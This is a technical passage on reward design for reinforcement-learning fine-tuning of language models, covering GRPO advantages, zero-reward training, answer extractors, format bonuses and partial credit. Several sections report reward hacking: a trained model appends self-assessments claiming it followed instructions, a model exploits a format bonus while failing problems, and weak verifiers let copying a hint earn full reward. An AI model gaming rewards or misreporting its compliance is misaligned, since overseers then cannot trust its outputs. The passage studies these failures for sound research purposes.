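| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on a near miss therefore grows as the model improves, from −0.38 when one of the eight outputs in a group succeeds to −2.65 when seven do, and an apology in the same group gets the same penalty.

Bay and Yearick add these advantages up. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and any division by length, the GRPO update for one prompt is

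σ × (average gradient of the successes − average gradient of the failures), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Each gradient here is the gradient of an output's log probability, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With one success in eight outputs, the success contributes its advantage divided by the group size, 2.65/8 = 0.33, and the seven failures together contribute 7 × (−0.38)/8 = −0.33. Both equal σ in size. If the failures are one near miss and six apologies, the near miss has a weight of 1/7 in the average over failures, the same as each apology.

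Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is σ² instead of σ. With one success in eight, the factor is 44% of its value for an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter that set its success rate. For the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO raised the mean success rate to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. The simulation contained no language model, so learning on one prompt could not affect another.

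A small example shows what happens on average over many samples. Suppose a policy has only three possible outputs and uses a softmax, which gives each output a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The expected reward J changes with an output's score at the rate p(r − J), where p is the output's probability and r its reward. If the exact answer has probability 0.1, J is also 0.1:

| Output | Probability | Reward | Change in score, p(r − J) |
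|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.1 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Near miss | 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Apology | 0.6 | 0 | −0.06 |

The apology's score falls twice as much as the near miss's, but only because the policy writes the apology twice as often. Adding these changes to the scores raises the probability of the exact answer from 10% to 11.3%, lowers that of the apology from 60% to 58.5%, and raises that of the near miss from 30% to 30.2%. If the near miss had started at 60% and the apology at 30%, the near miss would have lost probability and the apology would have gained a little, because this reward lowers the score of the more common failure more, whatever its quality.

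With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the whole objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). The near miss and the apology have the same r, so their ratio stays at 1 to 2 however long training continues. Both become rare if the starting model produces the exact answer often enough. But if it almost never does, the best policy may still produce the apology most of the time.

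### What shared parameters and length change

A language model writes one token at a time, so two outputs that begin alike use the same probabilities up to the point where they differ. This can help a near miss. Suppose a group contains 1994-03-07, 1994-3-7 and six apologies that all begin with "I'm sorry". The opening "1994-" gets +2.65 from the exact answer and −0.38 from the near miss, a net of +2.27. The opening "I'm sorry" gets −0.38 six times, a total of −2.27. After "1994-", training favours "0" over "3". The model therefore becomes more likely to attempt a date and to write it in the right format.

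The advantages in a group sum to zero, so whenever the apologies' advantages have a negative total, the dates' advantages have a positive one. Training should also reinforce the parameters that help the model work out the month from "March", since both dates depend on them. This effect requires at least one success in the group, and its size in a large network is hard to predict.

GRPO's division by output length penalizes short failures more per token than long ones, and near misses are often short. In a group of eight answers with one success, a six-token near miss gets −0.063 per token, a twelve-token apology −0.032, and a 300-token ramble about −0.001, so the failure closest to the right answer gets the largest penalty per token. Liu and colleagues note that the division also favours short correct answers over long ones. They found the same division in several popular open-source implementations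 of PPO, although PPO's own objective does not include it.

One argument for keeping the average over a response's tokens is that, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) observes, it prevents long responses from counting for more than short ones. The ramble has fifty times as many penalised tokens as the near miss, so without the average it can dominate the update. Removing the average would equalise the penalty per token instead of the weight per response, but neither method distinguishes near misses from filler.

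An exact-match reward also scores a lucky guess the same as a reasoned answer, and GRPO amplifies rare successes. In a group of sixteen, a lone success gets an advantage of +3.87 even if the model guessed. Wang and colleagues found that 56% of the problems in a standard mathematics training set have types of answers that are fairly easy to guess, such as small integers. Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage regardless of how many answers in the group are correct. A half-billion-parameter model trained with SignBalance averaged 36.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2 with GRPO. SignBalance still gives all the failures in a group the same penalty.

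### Training with no correct answers

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, deliberately chose a task on which their model failed every attempt. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading away from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and identifies the central node and the node at the end of one branch. The model has to write the path between them. In the hard version, the centre has ten branches of ten nodes each. A program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with the true path, so a path with one wrong node gets the same reward as an apology. The task needs no outside knowledge, and the researchers could set its difficulty by changing the number and length of the branches.

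The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, with groups of five outputs, and limited each run to 24 hours or 1,000 iterations. With Dr. GRPO, the model never sampled a correct path and scored zero on the test graphs. They expected this, and then tried three methods that others had designed for sparse rewards.

VinePPO aims to assign credit more precisely. It splits an answer into steps and samples several continuations (three in this experiment) from just before and just after each step. The difference between the two average rewards is the step's advantage. Here every continuation failed, so every advantage was zero. Sampling more continuations did not help, nor did training for about five times as long.

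Progress Rewards is a dense reward, which scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer. It resembles VinePPO, except that a different policy, the prover, writes the continuations. The standard prover takes the best of four attempts by the starting model, and it also failed every time. Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero scores to about 50% and 60% of the steps, but the policy still solved nothing. Its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the context window. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. The policy may be unable to finish the search from a step that is useful to a stronger prover.

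Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning is meant to increase diversity by rewarding the model for at least one success in N attempts. When failure is almost certain, its formula gives failed outputs very large weights. Prakash and Buvanesh tested the method on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO could learn to solve. The large negative updates again led the model to repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

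All four methods did solve graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures. But the experiment does not test partial credit for near misses. VinePPO and Progress Rewards both derive their step scores from exact final successes, and neither rewards a path merely because most of its nodes are right.

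The model learned the hard task when the researchers mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of five-by-five graphs, without changing the algorithm, Dr. GRPO. It solved the easier graphs first and then began to solve the hard ones. The weaker of the two provers had trained only on five-by-five graphs, so its 65% on the hard graphs came entirely from transfer.

Not every easier task worked. A model trained with added graphs that had two branches of five nodes often explored only two branches and then committed to an answer. A model trained with added graphs that had five branches of two nodes solved those graphs by looking up a single connection and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Training on an equal mix of all three easier sets and the hard one did succeed,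 so a developer may not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

Prakash and Buvanesh explain the result as a transfer of skills. A model that has learned to follow a branch to its end and return to the centre can search by combining these moves, which is much easier than finding a long sequence of individual tokens by chance. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also used only one model and one artificial task. The method requires some success on the easier examples.

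Verma reports a similar failure in an ordinary project. The first serious run in the book stayed at a reward of 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the base model and every answer in every group was wrong. Verma fixed it with an easier starting task, a curriculum that raised the difficulty gradually, and a check before training for groups with both right and wrong answers. The book also recommends deciding beforehand when to stop a run that produces no rewards.

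Such a check needs enough samples. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 300 attempts in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 failures are fairly good evidence of a rate below 1%. Eight failures are very weak evidence. The prompt format also matters. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when given the bare question and 0.0% with the prompt template that DeepSeek had used to train R1-Zero. A score of zero can therefore result from an unsuitable prompt rather than a lack of ability.

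### Output diversity before training

Two models with the same average accuracy can produce very different numbers of unanimous groups. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, and another always solves ten of them and never solves the rest. Both average 10%, but with groups of eight, 43% of the first model's groups are unanimous, compared with all of the second model's.

Instruction tuning can push a model towards the second case because it concentrates probability on a few ways of replying. If a tuned model begins its reply to a prompt with an apology 95% of the time, all eight outputs in a group will do so 66% of the time. If it begins with an apology 60% of the time, the chance that all eight do so falls to under 2%.

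Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, measured how supervised tuning affects later reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 programming problems and saved five versions, taken after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight, rewarding only programs that passed every test. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

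They also measured the entropy of each version before reinforcement learning. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when one token is certain. More supervised training raised the share of single attempts that passed but lowered the entropy, and the results of GRPO became worse:

| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Single attempts that passed before GRPO | Best chance of a pass in ten attempts during GRPO |
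|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The usual practice of choosing the version with the best single-attempt score would have selected the worst starting point. By step 200, the success rate of the most heavily tuned version had fallen to 2%. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answers. According to Aphale and Liu, most groups of eight are all wrong when the success rate is below 8.3%. Doubling the group size only halves this threshold.

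The same procedure did not cause this harm in a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its versions began with success rates between 35% and 41%, well above the threshold, and all finished at about the same level. Heavy supervised tuning may therefore matter much less when the model already solves many of the problems.

The evidence that entropy was the cause is weaker than it appears from the table. Supervised training changed many things at once, and across the Qwen runs the single-attempt score predicted the outcome slightly better than entropy did, though in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.75, against +0.69). The version with 1.9 passes was below the researchers' proposed entropy cutoff of 0.18, yet it did best in a larger evaluation with 128 samples per problem. The least and most heavily tuned versions were also much closer in that evaluation, at 59.7% and 55.3%. Unanimous groups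 do not explain the initial fall in the success rate either, since a group with no gradient cannot make a model worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters, and leftover momentum in the optimiser did further damage once the gradient had gone.

Their probe measured entropy only at the first token of the reply, where a model commits to a preamble or an apology. A model can open every reply the same way and still vary its answers, so low entropy there can warn of uniform answers but doesn't directly measure how varied they are.

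In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version had nearly identical curves for reward, accuracy and response length, and the tuned model ended slightly more accurate. This suggests that developers need not avoid tuned models as a starting point.

But the reward in that experiment scored wrong answers above filler. It gave 1 for the right format and −1 for the wrong one, plus 2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong answer and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. A wrong answer in the right format therefore scored −0.5, while an apology with no formatted answer would score −3, so a group of failures could contain different rewards. The training puzzles also varied in difficulty, from three islanders to seven. Before training, the base model solved 34%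 of the three-person puzzles and none of the seven-person ones, so the data already included easier examples of the kind that Prakash and Buvanesh had to add. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on how often a model succeeds on its training prompts and how much its outputs vary, rather than on whether it has been instruction-tuned.

### Repairs that leave the reward alone

Developers can reduce the number of all-wrong groups without changing the reward, but a near miss and an apology in the same mixed group will still get the same advantage.

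When the model never succeeds, adding easier data is the remedy with the best evidence, provided that the easier examples teach something the hard ones need. Many factual questions don't meet that condition. Training on easier birthdays, for example, won't help a model find the birthday of an obscure parish clerk. Where the method applies, the order of the examples may matter too. Xie and colleagues report that a well-designed curriculum did better than the same data in random order.

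DAPO, short for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains enough mixed ones, so every group in the batch contributes to the update. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO was the fastest of the three methods they compared, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. DAPO cannot produce a success that the model never samples. If a model always apologises in response to some prompt, DAPO discards that prompt's group each time, and only training on other prompts can change the habit.

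A developer who knows the right answer can insert it into the group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that chooses which of two descriptions better fits a person's emotions in a video. When all four sampled choices were wrong, the correct label was added as a fifth output. This label received an advantage of +u and each wrong choice received −u, where u is one minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. If that probability was 0.2, the correct label got +0.8 and each wrong choice got −0.8.

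In their full system, inserting the reference raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.2% on descriptions with deliberate errors, and from 78.9% to 79.8% on ordinary pairs. These gains are modest and come from a single comparison, on a task with only two possible labels. Inserting a reference is harder when a good reply involves long reasoning. If the developer has only the final answer, adding it alone may teach the model to skip the reasoning. The update also resembles supervised training on that answer, so it can again teach the model to state facts it does not know.

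*Know What You Know* (2026) needs no reference because it gives every output in an all-wrong group a base advantage of −1, which it then adjusts according to the model's uncertainty. If all eight outputs are apologies, this could help make apologies less likely. But if all eight are near misses, they become less likely too, and some of their probability may go to apologies.

A supervised warm start gives the model examples of good answers before reinforcement learning begins. Verma recommends it partly because it takes little compute and tests the data and software. In one run on a few hundred worked solutions, the model's next-token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. That figure can be misleading because the model is always given the correct preceding text when it predicts each token, so Verma advises also checking what the model writes on its own.

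A warm start requires good demonstrations, and more warm-start training is not always better. Aphale and Liu tried to improve their most heavily tuned Qwen version with a KL penalty and with label smoothing, which discourages a model from assigning too much probability to any one token. Neither made it perform as well as the lightly tuned version. A developer who uses a warm start should therefore save several early versions and test each with groups of samples before choosing one. The most useful starting point is a version that sometimes succeeds on the training prompts and still gives varied answers, even if another version has a higher single-attempt score.

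## Correct answers marked wrong because of added words

An exact-match reward can give a correct answer 0, the same score it gives an apology. Most outputs contain reasoning or a greeting as well as the answer, so developers seldom compare the whole text with the reference. They use an answer extractor, a program that searches the text for the final answer, and compare only what it returns. If the extractor returns nothing or includes an extra word, the match fails even though the answer is correct.

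### Extraction and comparison

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, prints a simple extractor. It first searches for LaTeX boxes, written \boxed{…}, and returns the contents of the last one. If there is no box, it returns whatever follows "final answer" and a colon or equals sign, up to the end of the line. Failing that, it does the same with "answer". The reward is 1 if the result equals the reference, ignoring spaces at either end, and 0 otherwise. For the date prompt, the code gives these rewards:

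| Output | Extracted text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 1994-03-07 | 1994-03-07 | 1 |
| Answer: 1994-03-07 (a Monday) | 1994-03-07 (a Monday) | 0 |
| The answer is 1994-03-07. | nothing | 0 |
| Sure, here is the date: 1994-03-07 | nothing | 0 |
| I'm sorry, but I'm not able to help with that date. | nothing | 0 |

Four of the outputs give the right date, but three of those four score 0. The pattern for boxes also doesn't allow braces inside the box, so the code misses a correct fraction written in LaTeX.

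Extractors also affect how much a model seems to have learned. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. On one science question, the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the trained model ends with a boxed B. An extractor that accepts only boxes would mark the base model's correct answer wrong, so the change in format would look like progress. With an extractor that accepts either form, the trained model still scored 9.8 points higher than the base model, so training had improved more than the format.

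### Longer answers in the SanSi experiment

Exact match can fall sharply while the share of correct answers stays the same. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward came from a second model, SanSi, which takes a question and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. SanSi runs its input through the same layers up to eight times, and the researchers can read its probabilities after any pass. For each question, they sampled eight answers from SmolLM2, gave SanSi the distinct ones as options, and used each answer's probability as its reward.

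Gan and colleagues used the reference answers only after this training, on 3,000 test questions, to measure exact match and to have another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade whether each answer was correct in substance.

| | Graded correct | Exact match | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.0% | 32.5% | 2.6 |
| After training, reward read after one pass | 37.5% | 9.6% | 5.5 |
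| After training, reward read after eight passes | 52.1% | 32.2% | 3.6 |

The one-pass reward sharply lowered accuracy as measured by exact match, but made little difference overall according to the grader. The eight-pass reward had no effect on exact-match accuracy, but raised accuracy by 15 points according to the grader. The measures differed because the answers had become longer, and exact match rejects correct answers that contain added words. A typical rejected answer was "Dr. Socrates (1935)", where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". With the one-pass reward, about 28% of all answers were correct but failed exact match, up from 4.6% before training.

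The grades seem reliable because the grader accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly and rejected all 499 that the researchers had paired with a different question. The one-pass reward raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 37.0% to 37.5%, but it raised accuracy by 11.6 points on one of the four question types and lowered it by 6.8 points on another.

The reward could not favour the shorter form because of a step that came before SanSi. To stop two wordings of one answer from competing as separate options, the program merged answers whose token F1 was at least 0.8. Token F1 measures the overlap in words between two texts. If one answer has n words and another adds k words to it, their F1 is

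2n / (2n + k).

Adding "(1935)" to the two-word answer "Dr. Socrates" gives a score of 4/5, which is just enough for both versions to count as one option. They therefore got the same probability and the same advantage. Under this formula, an answer could grow by up to half its length and still earn the same reward as the shorter one.

Gan and colleagues call this part of the cause. It explains why the reward did not stop the answers from growing, but not why they grew. The program also merged answers in the eight-pass runs, where they grew by one word on average instead of three, so the quality of the reward probably matters too. If the reward had been exact match, the model would probably have kept the short form, since about a third of its answers matched at the start. A strict reward is riskier for a model that never writes the required form.

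### Added openings and closings

In other tasks, the added words can make the output fail the task itself. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and tested the resulting models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. One reward came from Rubric-ARM, a model that writes criteria for a prompt and compares two responses against them.

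After GRPO with that reward, 133 of the 541 responses ended with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the starting model. Of these, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one for the starting model. The trained model also opened 117 responses with a bold line or a heading, up from 17.

IFEval's strict criterion checks the response as written, while its loose criterion also checks it without its first line, without its last line and without bold or italic marks. The share of prompts passed fell from 72.1% to 63.4% under the strict criterion but rose from 74.5% to 75.4% under the loose one. Most of the strict loss therefore came from what the model had added around its answers.

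Failing these responses under the strict criterion may have been correct. If a prompt asks for a reply entirely in capitals, a closing sentence in lower case breaks the instruction, whereas "Dr. Socrates (1935)" still answers the question. On a second test, the same model failed 63% of the instructions about capitalisation, compared with 4% for the starting model. A model trained with a related reward rarely added self-assessments but still failed 34% of these instructions, so self-assessments can't explain all such failures. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so another run might give different figures.

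### Format bonuses

Developers often pay the model for putting its answer where the extractor will find it. Let c be 1 if the extracted answer is right and 0 otherwise, let f be 1 if the output has the required wrapper, such as a box or a pair of tags, and let b be the bonus. The reward is then

r = c + b × f.

In *Large Language Models Reasoning Abilities Under Non-Ideal Conditions After RL-Fine-Tuning*, Tian, Blaschko and colleagues (2025) used a sum of this kind to train instruction-tuned models. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses a weighted sum and also penalises any text after the closing tag, which discourages closing remarks like those Liu and Wang found.

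When every output in a group is wrong, c is 0 for all of them, so their rewards differ only in the bonus. If some outputs have the wrapper and others don't, GRPO reinforces the wrapped ones as strongly as if they were correct, even when the bonus is only 0.01.

The textbook's format bonus can reward a refusal over a correct answer. It adds 0.2 if the output contains "Step" or "Therefore", and 0.3 if the extractor returns anything. The output "Therefore, my answer: I'm not able to help with that date" earns 0.5. The correct date alone, 1994-03-07, earns nothing because the code requires a box or the word "answer" before it. If a group contains this refusal, the bare date and six other outputs that earn nothing, GRPO assigns the refusal an advantage of +2.65 and the correct date −0.38.

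A correct answer in the group reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose that the format bonus b is 0.5 and a group has one correct wrapped answer, three wrapped apologies and four outputs without the wrapper. Their rewards are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and their advantages are +2.32, +0.26 and −0.77. Training still makes the wrapped apologies more likely because their advantage is positive. Verma's book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a model that exploited such a bonus by using the right format while failing the problems.

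Once every output has the wrapper, the bonus adds the same amount to each, so it stops mattering. Its defenders can therefore call it a temporary aid that teaches the model where to put its answer. How much harm it does while the model learns the format depends on how often the model's answers are right.

### Evidence on format rewards

The best-known evidence against format rewards comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, March 2025), which applied GRPO directly to ten base models using mathematics problems. The default reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared this with a version that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed answer.

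With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the default reward, the average score on the mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for the Llama model and from 40.3% to 55.2% for the Qwen model. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a format penalty punishes many correct attempts by a model that can't yet follow the format. That explains the Llama result better than the Qwen one, since the Qwen model had little trouble with the format.

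This was a severe test because a wrong answer in a box scored 1 point more than a right answer without one, if the other rewards stayed at 1 and 0. GRPO ignores any constant added to all the rewards in a group, so subtracting 1 for a missing box has the same effect as adding 1 for including one. A smaller bonus would do less harm in groups that contain correct answers, but not in groups where every answer is wrong.

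Later evidence is mostly indirect. The trained model in *Same Answer, New Box* comes from the SimpleRL-Zoo release, and it boxed its answer although the default reward depended only on correctness. A correctness reward can teach the format by itself if the extractor looks for boxes and the model sometimes writes them. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B and found that asking for "Answer:" instead of the box that the model naturally writes made its reasoning less stable. This supports the view that an unfamiliar format can harm reasoning, although the team changed the prompt, not the reward.

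However, the puzzle-solving models of Xie and colleagues learned well with a reward that included points for format, and *Guided-RLVR* shows that researchers still use format rewards in 2026. These cases show that such rewards can work, but a comparison with and without them would be stronger evidence. The risk is probably lower for instruction-tuned models, which usually follow a requested format from the start.

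### Matching the prompt to the model's habits

The easiest fix is to ask for the format the model already uses, as Qwen Pilot recommends. Zeng and colleagues similarly gave their weaker models simpler prompts after more complex ones had made training unstable. Asking for a familiar format lets the same reward function compare more of the correct answers with the reference answer.

The developer first has to find out each model's habits, which may differ between tasks. Comparing models also becomes harder, because a difference in scores may come from the prompts. A model's habitual format may not suit its users either. For example, a boxed answer is convenient in mathematics but odd in a reply about a date.

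Developers can instead teach the format with supervised examples before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tried this on Mistral-Small-24B with about 15,000 short worked solutions. The supervised model began reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than the plain base model but finished with lower accuracy than the base model reached through reinforcement learning. Supervised training for 500 steps limited the model more than training for 100 steps did.

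### A more tolerant extractor

A tolerant extractor accepts several forms, or accepts any output that contains the reference answer. The second rule can work well as a measurement. Gan and colleagues found that 34.5% of answers before training contained the reference as a run of whole words, while 37.0% were graded correct. With the reward read after four passes, the figures were 49.7% and 51.1%.

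The same rule is dangerous as a reward because it encourages the model to guess several answers at once. Suppose a source gives a date as 07/03/1994, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance this means 7 March and a 40% chance it means 3 July. Writing only the more likely date scores 0.6 on average, while writing both scores 1. In the SanSi experiment, the grader classified at most 0.7% of answers as offering several candidates with one of them right. But that experiment didn't reward answers for containing the reference, so the low figure doesn't show that a containment rule would be safe.

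*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists tolerance of extraction errors among seven common ways developers weaken a checking program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case of another weakness, checking only part of an answer. A model has to translate a string of digits one at a time, but the program checks only the last pair, which a hint in the prompt reveals. Copying the hint in the required format therefore earns the same reward as translating the whole string.

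Tolerating added words also removes any pressure to be brief, as merging similar answers did in the SanSi experiment. A sensible compromise is to allow the answer to appear in different places but check its content strictly. An extractor might accept a box, a labelled line or a closing sentence, take only the last of these, and reject it if it contains more than one candidate. This still requires rules for harmless additions such as "(1935)". A judge model could handle these additions without rules, but it may have its own biases.

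### Paying for format only when the answer is right

*What Broke & Why* recommends multiplying by correctness instead of adding the bonus to it. One way to write this is

r = c × (1 + b × f).

Every wrong answer now gets a reward of 0, with or without the wrapper, so filler gets no reward for being well formed. In the group with one correct answer and three wrapped apologies, each apology's advantage changes from +0.26 to −0.38. However, the model again learns nothing, not even the format, from a group in which every answer is wrong.

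Under GRPO, this rule has an effect only if the extractor is tolerant. If the extractor finds answers only inside the wrapper, every answer it marks correct earns 1 + b and everything else earns 0. GRPO's standardisation then removes the effect of b, which leaves the plain correctness reward. With a tolerant extractor, a correct answer earns 1 outside the wrapper and slightly more, 1 + b, inside it, so the model can learn the format from its own correct answers.

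Late in training, even a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose b is 0.2 and all eight answers in a group are correct, but one lacks the wrapper. Seven answers get a reward of 1.2 and the unwrapped one gets 1.0. GRPO gives the unwrapped answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give a single wrong answer among seven right ones. Dr. GRPO gives it only −0.175, compared with −1.05 for a wrong answer in its place.

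## Partial credit for near misses

Rewarding format only when the answer is correct has no effect on a group of responses that are all wrong. In such a group, partial credit can give near misses a higher reward than filler answers.

### A reward built around one known mistake

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so either 3x = −2y, which gives 67 pairs, or 4x = 3y, which gives 51. The total is 118, but this counts (0, 0) twice, so the right answer is 117. A model that answers 118 has done nearly all the work correctly and missed only the double count.

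The reward works as follows:

1. A boxed 117 earns 1.0.
2. A boxed 118 earns 0.6.
3. Any other response earns a process score. A 32-billion-parameter judge model reads the reasoning and looks for five steps: a correct algebraic approach (0.05), the right relations between x and y (0.05), correct use of the limits of ±100 (0.10), a correct count for at least one case (0.15) and the subtraction of the overlap (0.25).
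4. A response that repeats its steps without reaching 117 loses 0.3, and one that doesn't end with a box loses 0.5. No response scores below 0.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| 117 in a box | 1.0 |
| 118 in a box | 0.6 |
| 118 in a box, with repeated steps | 0.3 |
| Another number in a box, first four steps right | 0.35 |
| First four steps right, no box | 0 |
| An apology | 0 |

Later steps earn more because equal payments might teach the model to complete three steps and stop. The penalty for repetition is there because models often restate early steps when doing so earns credit again.

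Clay and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from two altered versions of it. They had fine-tuned one version on the correct answer and the other to avoid that answer. They then compared the graded reward with one that paid 1 for 117 and 0 for everything else, measuring how many of 128 samples were correct:

| Starting model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
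| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model succeeded regularly with the graded reward but only occasionally without it. It also found valid solutions that differed from the reference. The version that avoided the answer never recovered, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret this rise as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But a response without 117 can earn at most 0.6, so the model seems to have reached the maximum reward for wrong answers and stayed there.

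The researchers acknowledge that this was a very favourable test. They trained and tested on the same problem, and they knew its answer, its typical mistake and the steps of its solution. Few designers could write such a reward for each of several thousand problems. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the 0.6 reward for answering 118 from that of the process score. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiments showed that dense rewards do not always help a model that never succeeds.

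### How credit breaks the tie

Suppose a policy writes only two things in response to a prompt, a near miss with probability 0.3 and an apology with probability 0.7. Under an exact-match reward both earn 0 and neither changes. If the near miss earns 0.5, the expected reward J is 0.15, and the softmax update p(r − J) changes the scores by

near miss: 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.15) = +0.105

apology: 0.7 × (0 − 0.15) = −0.105.

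Adding these changes to the scores raises the probability of the near miss from 30% to 34.6%. A credit of 0.05 would produce changes a tenth as large.

With GRPO, the size of the credit does not affect the advantages when a group contains only near misses and apologies. In a group of two near misses and six apologies, each near miss gets an advantage of +1.73 and each apology gets −0.58, for any positive credit c. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so the advantages are +0.75c and −0.25c.

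Neither update contains the exact answer, but partial credit helps indirectly by making the model attempt the task more often, so later groups are more likely to include an exact answer. This works if the model can easily get from a near miss to the exact answer. For example, a solution that ends in 118 needs one more subtraction, and 1994-3-7 needs two zeros. If the question instead asks for a parish clerk's birthday and the designer credits any date in the right century, the model will apologise less and name more dates, but it will be hardly any more likely to give the right one.

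### Measuring closeness

For most tasks a program has to decide what is close. Clay and colleagues tried the simplest measure, edit distance, on a second task, in which a model had to produce a 68-character film quotation. If D is the number of single-character edits between the output and the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is

1 − D/n.

Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation in 0.5% of samples before training, 10.0% after training with a strict reward, and 48.8% after training with the edit-distance reward. Qwen2-1.5B started at 0.3% and reached 0.7% with the strict reward and 7.0% with the edit-distance reward. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, either before training or after training with either reward, so a graded score does not guarantee progress.

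The same measure gives odd results for the date prompt:

| Output | Edits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1994-03-07 | 0 | 1 |
| 1994-03-08 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1994-3-7 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Sure, here is the date: 1994-03-07 | 24 | 0.29 |
| I'm sorry, but I'm not able to help with that date. | 51 | 0 |

Edit distance correctly ranks the apology last. But it scores the wrong day above the right day written without its zeros, and far above the right day after a preamble. It therefore works best when a program has already extracted the answer and put it in a standard form, and even then a wrong digit lowers the score only slightly.

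Scoring code by its similarity to a reference raises the same difficulty. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to repair reported bugs, using developers' changes to public software as references. A response in the wrong format earned −1. Any other response earned a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the reference, calculated as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. Scoring didn't require running the repaired software, so the researchers could use a very large collection of past repairs.

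A reward based on matching characters can score a wrong repair higher than a correct one with different wording. Suppose the developer's one-line fix is "if n >= 0:". The line "if n <= 0:" reverses the comparison but scores 0.90, while "if not n < 0:", which means the same as the developer's fix for ordinary numbers, scores 0.70.

The trained model still scored 34.8 on repair, compared with 5.4 for the original model, when the researchers supplied the right files and allowed one attempt per bug. Much of that gain came from formatting, since the share of valid edits rose from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among valid edits, the original model repaired about 44% and the trained one about 36%, although these figures cover different sets of bugs. A fairer comparison is with a supervised version of the same model, which wrote valid edits 96.2% of the time and scored 29.6. This favours the reinforcement-learning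 method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained models on code repair with two kinds of similarity score, one comparing the text of the patches and the other using a language model to compare their meaning. Scoring by meaning gave better results. Textual similarity scores below 0.5 tended to guide training unreliably, while low scores for meaning were still informative. This fits the one-line example, in which different wording lowers the textual score of a correct repair.

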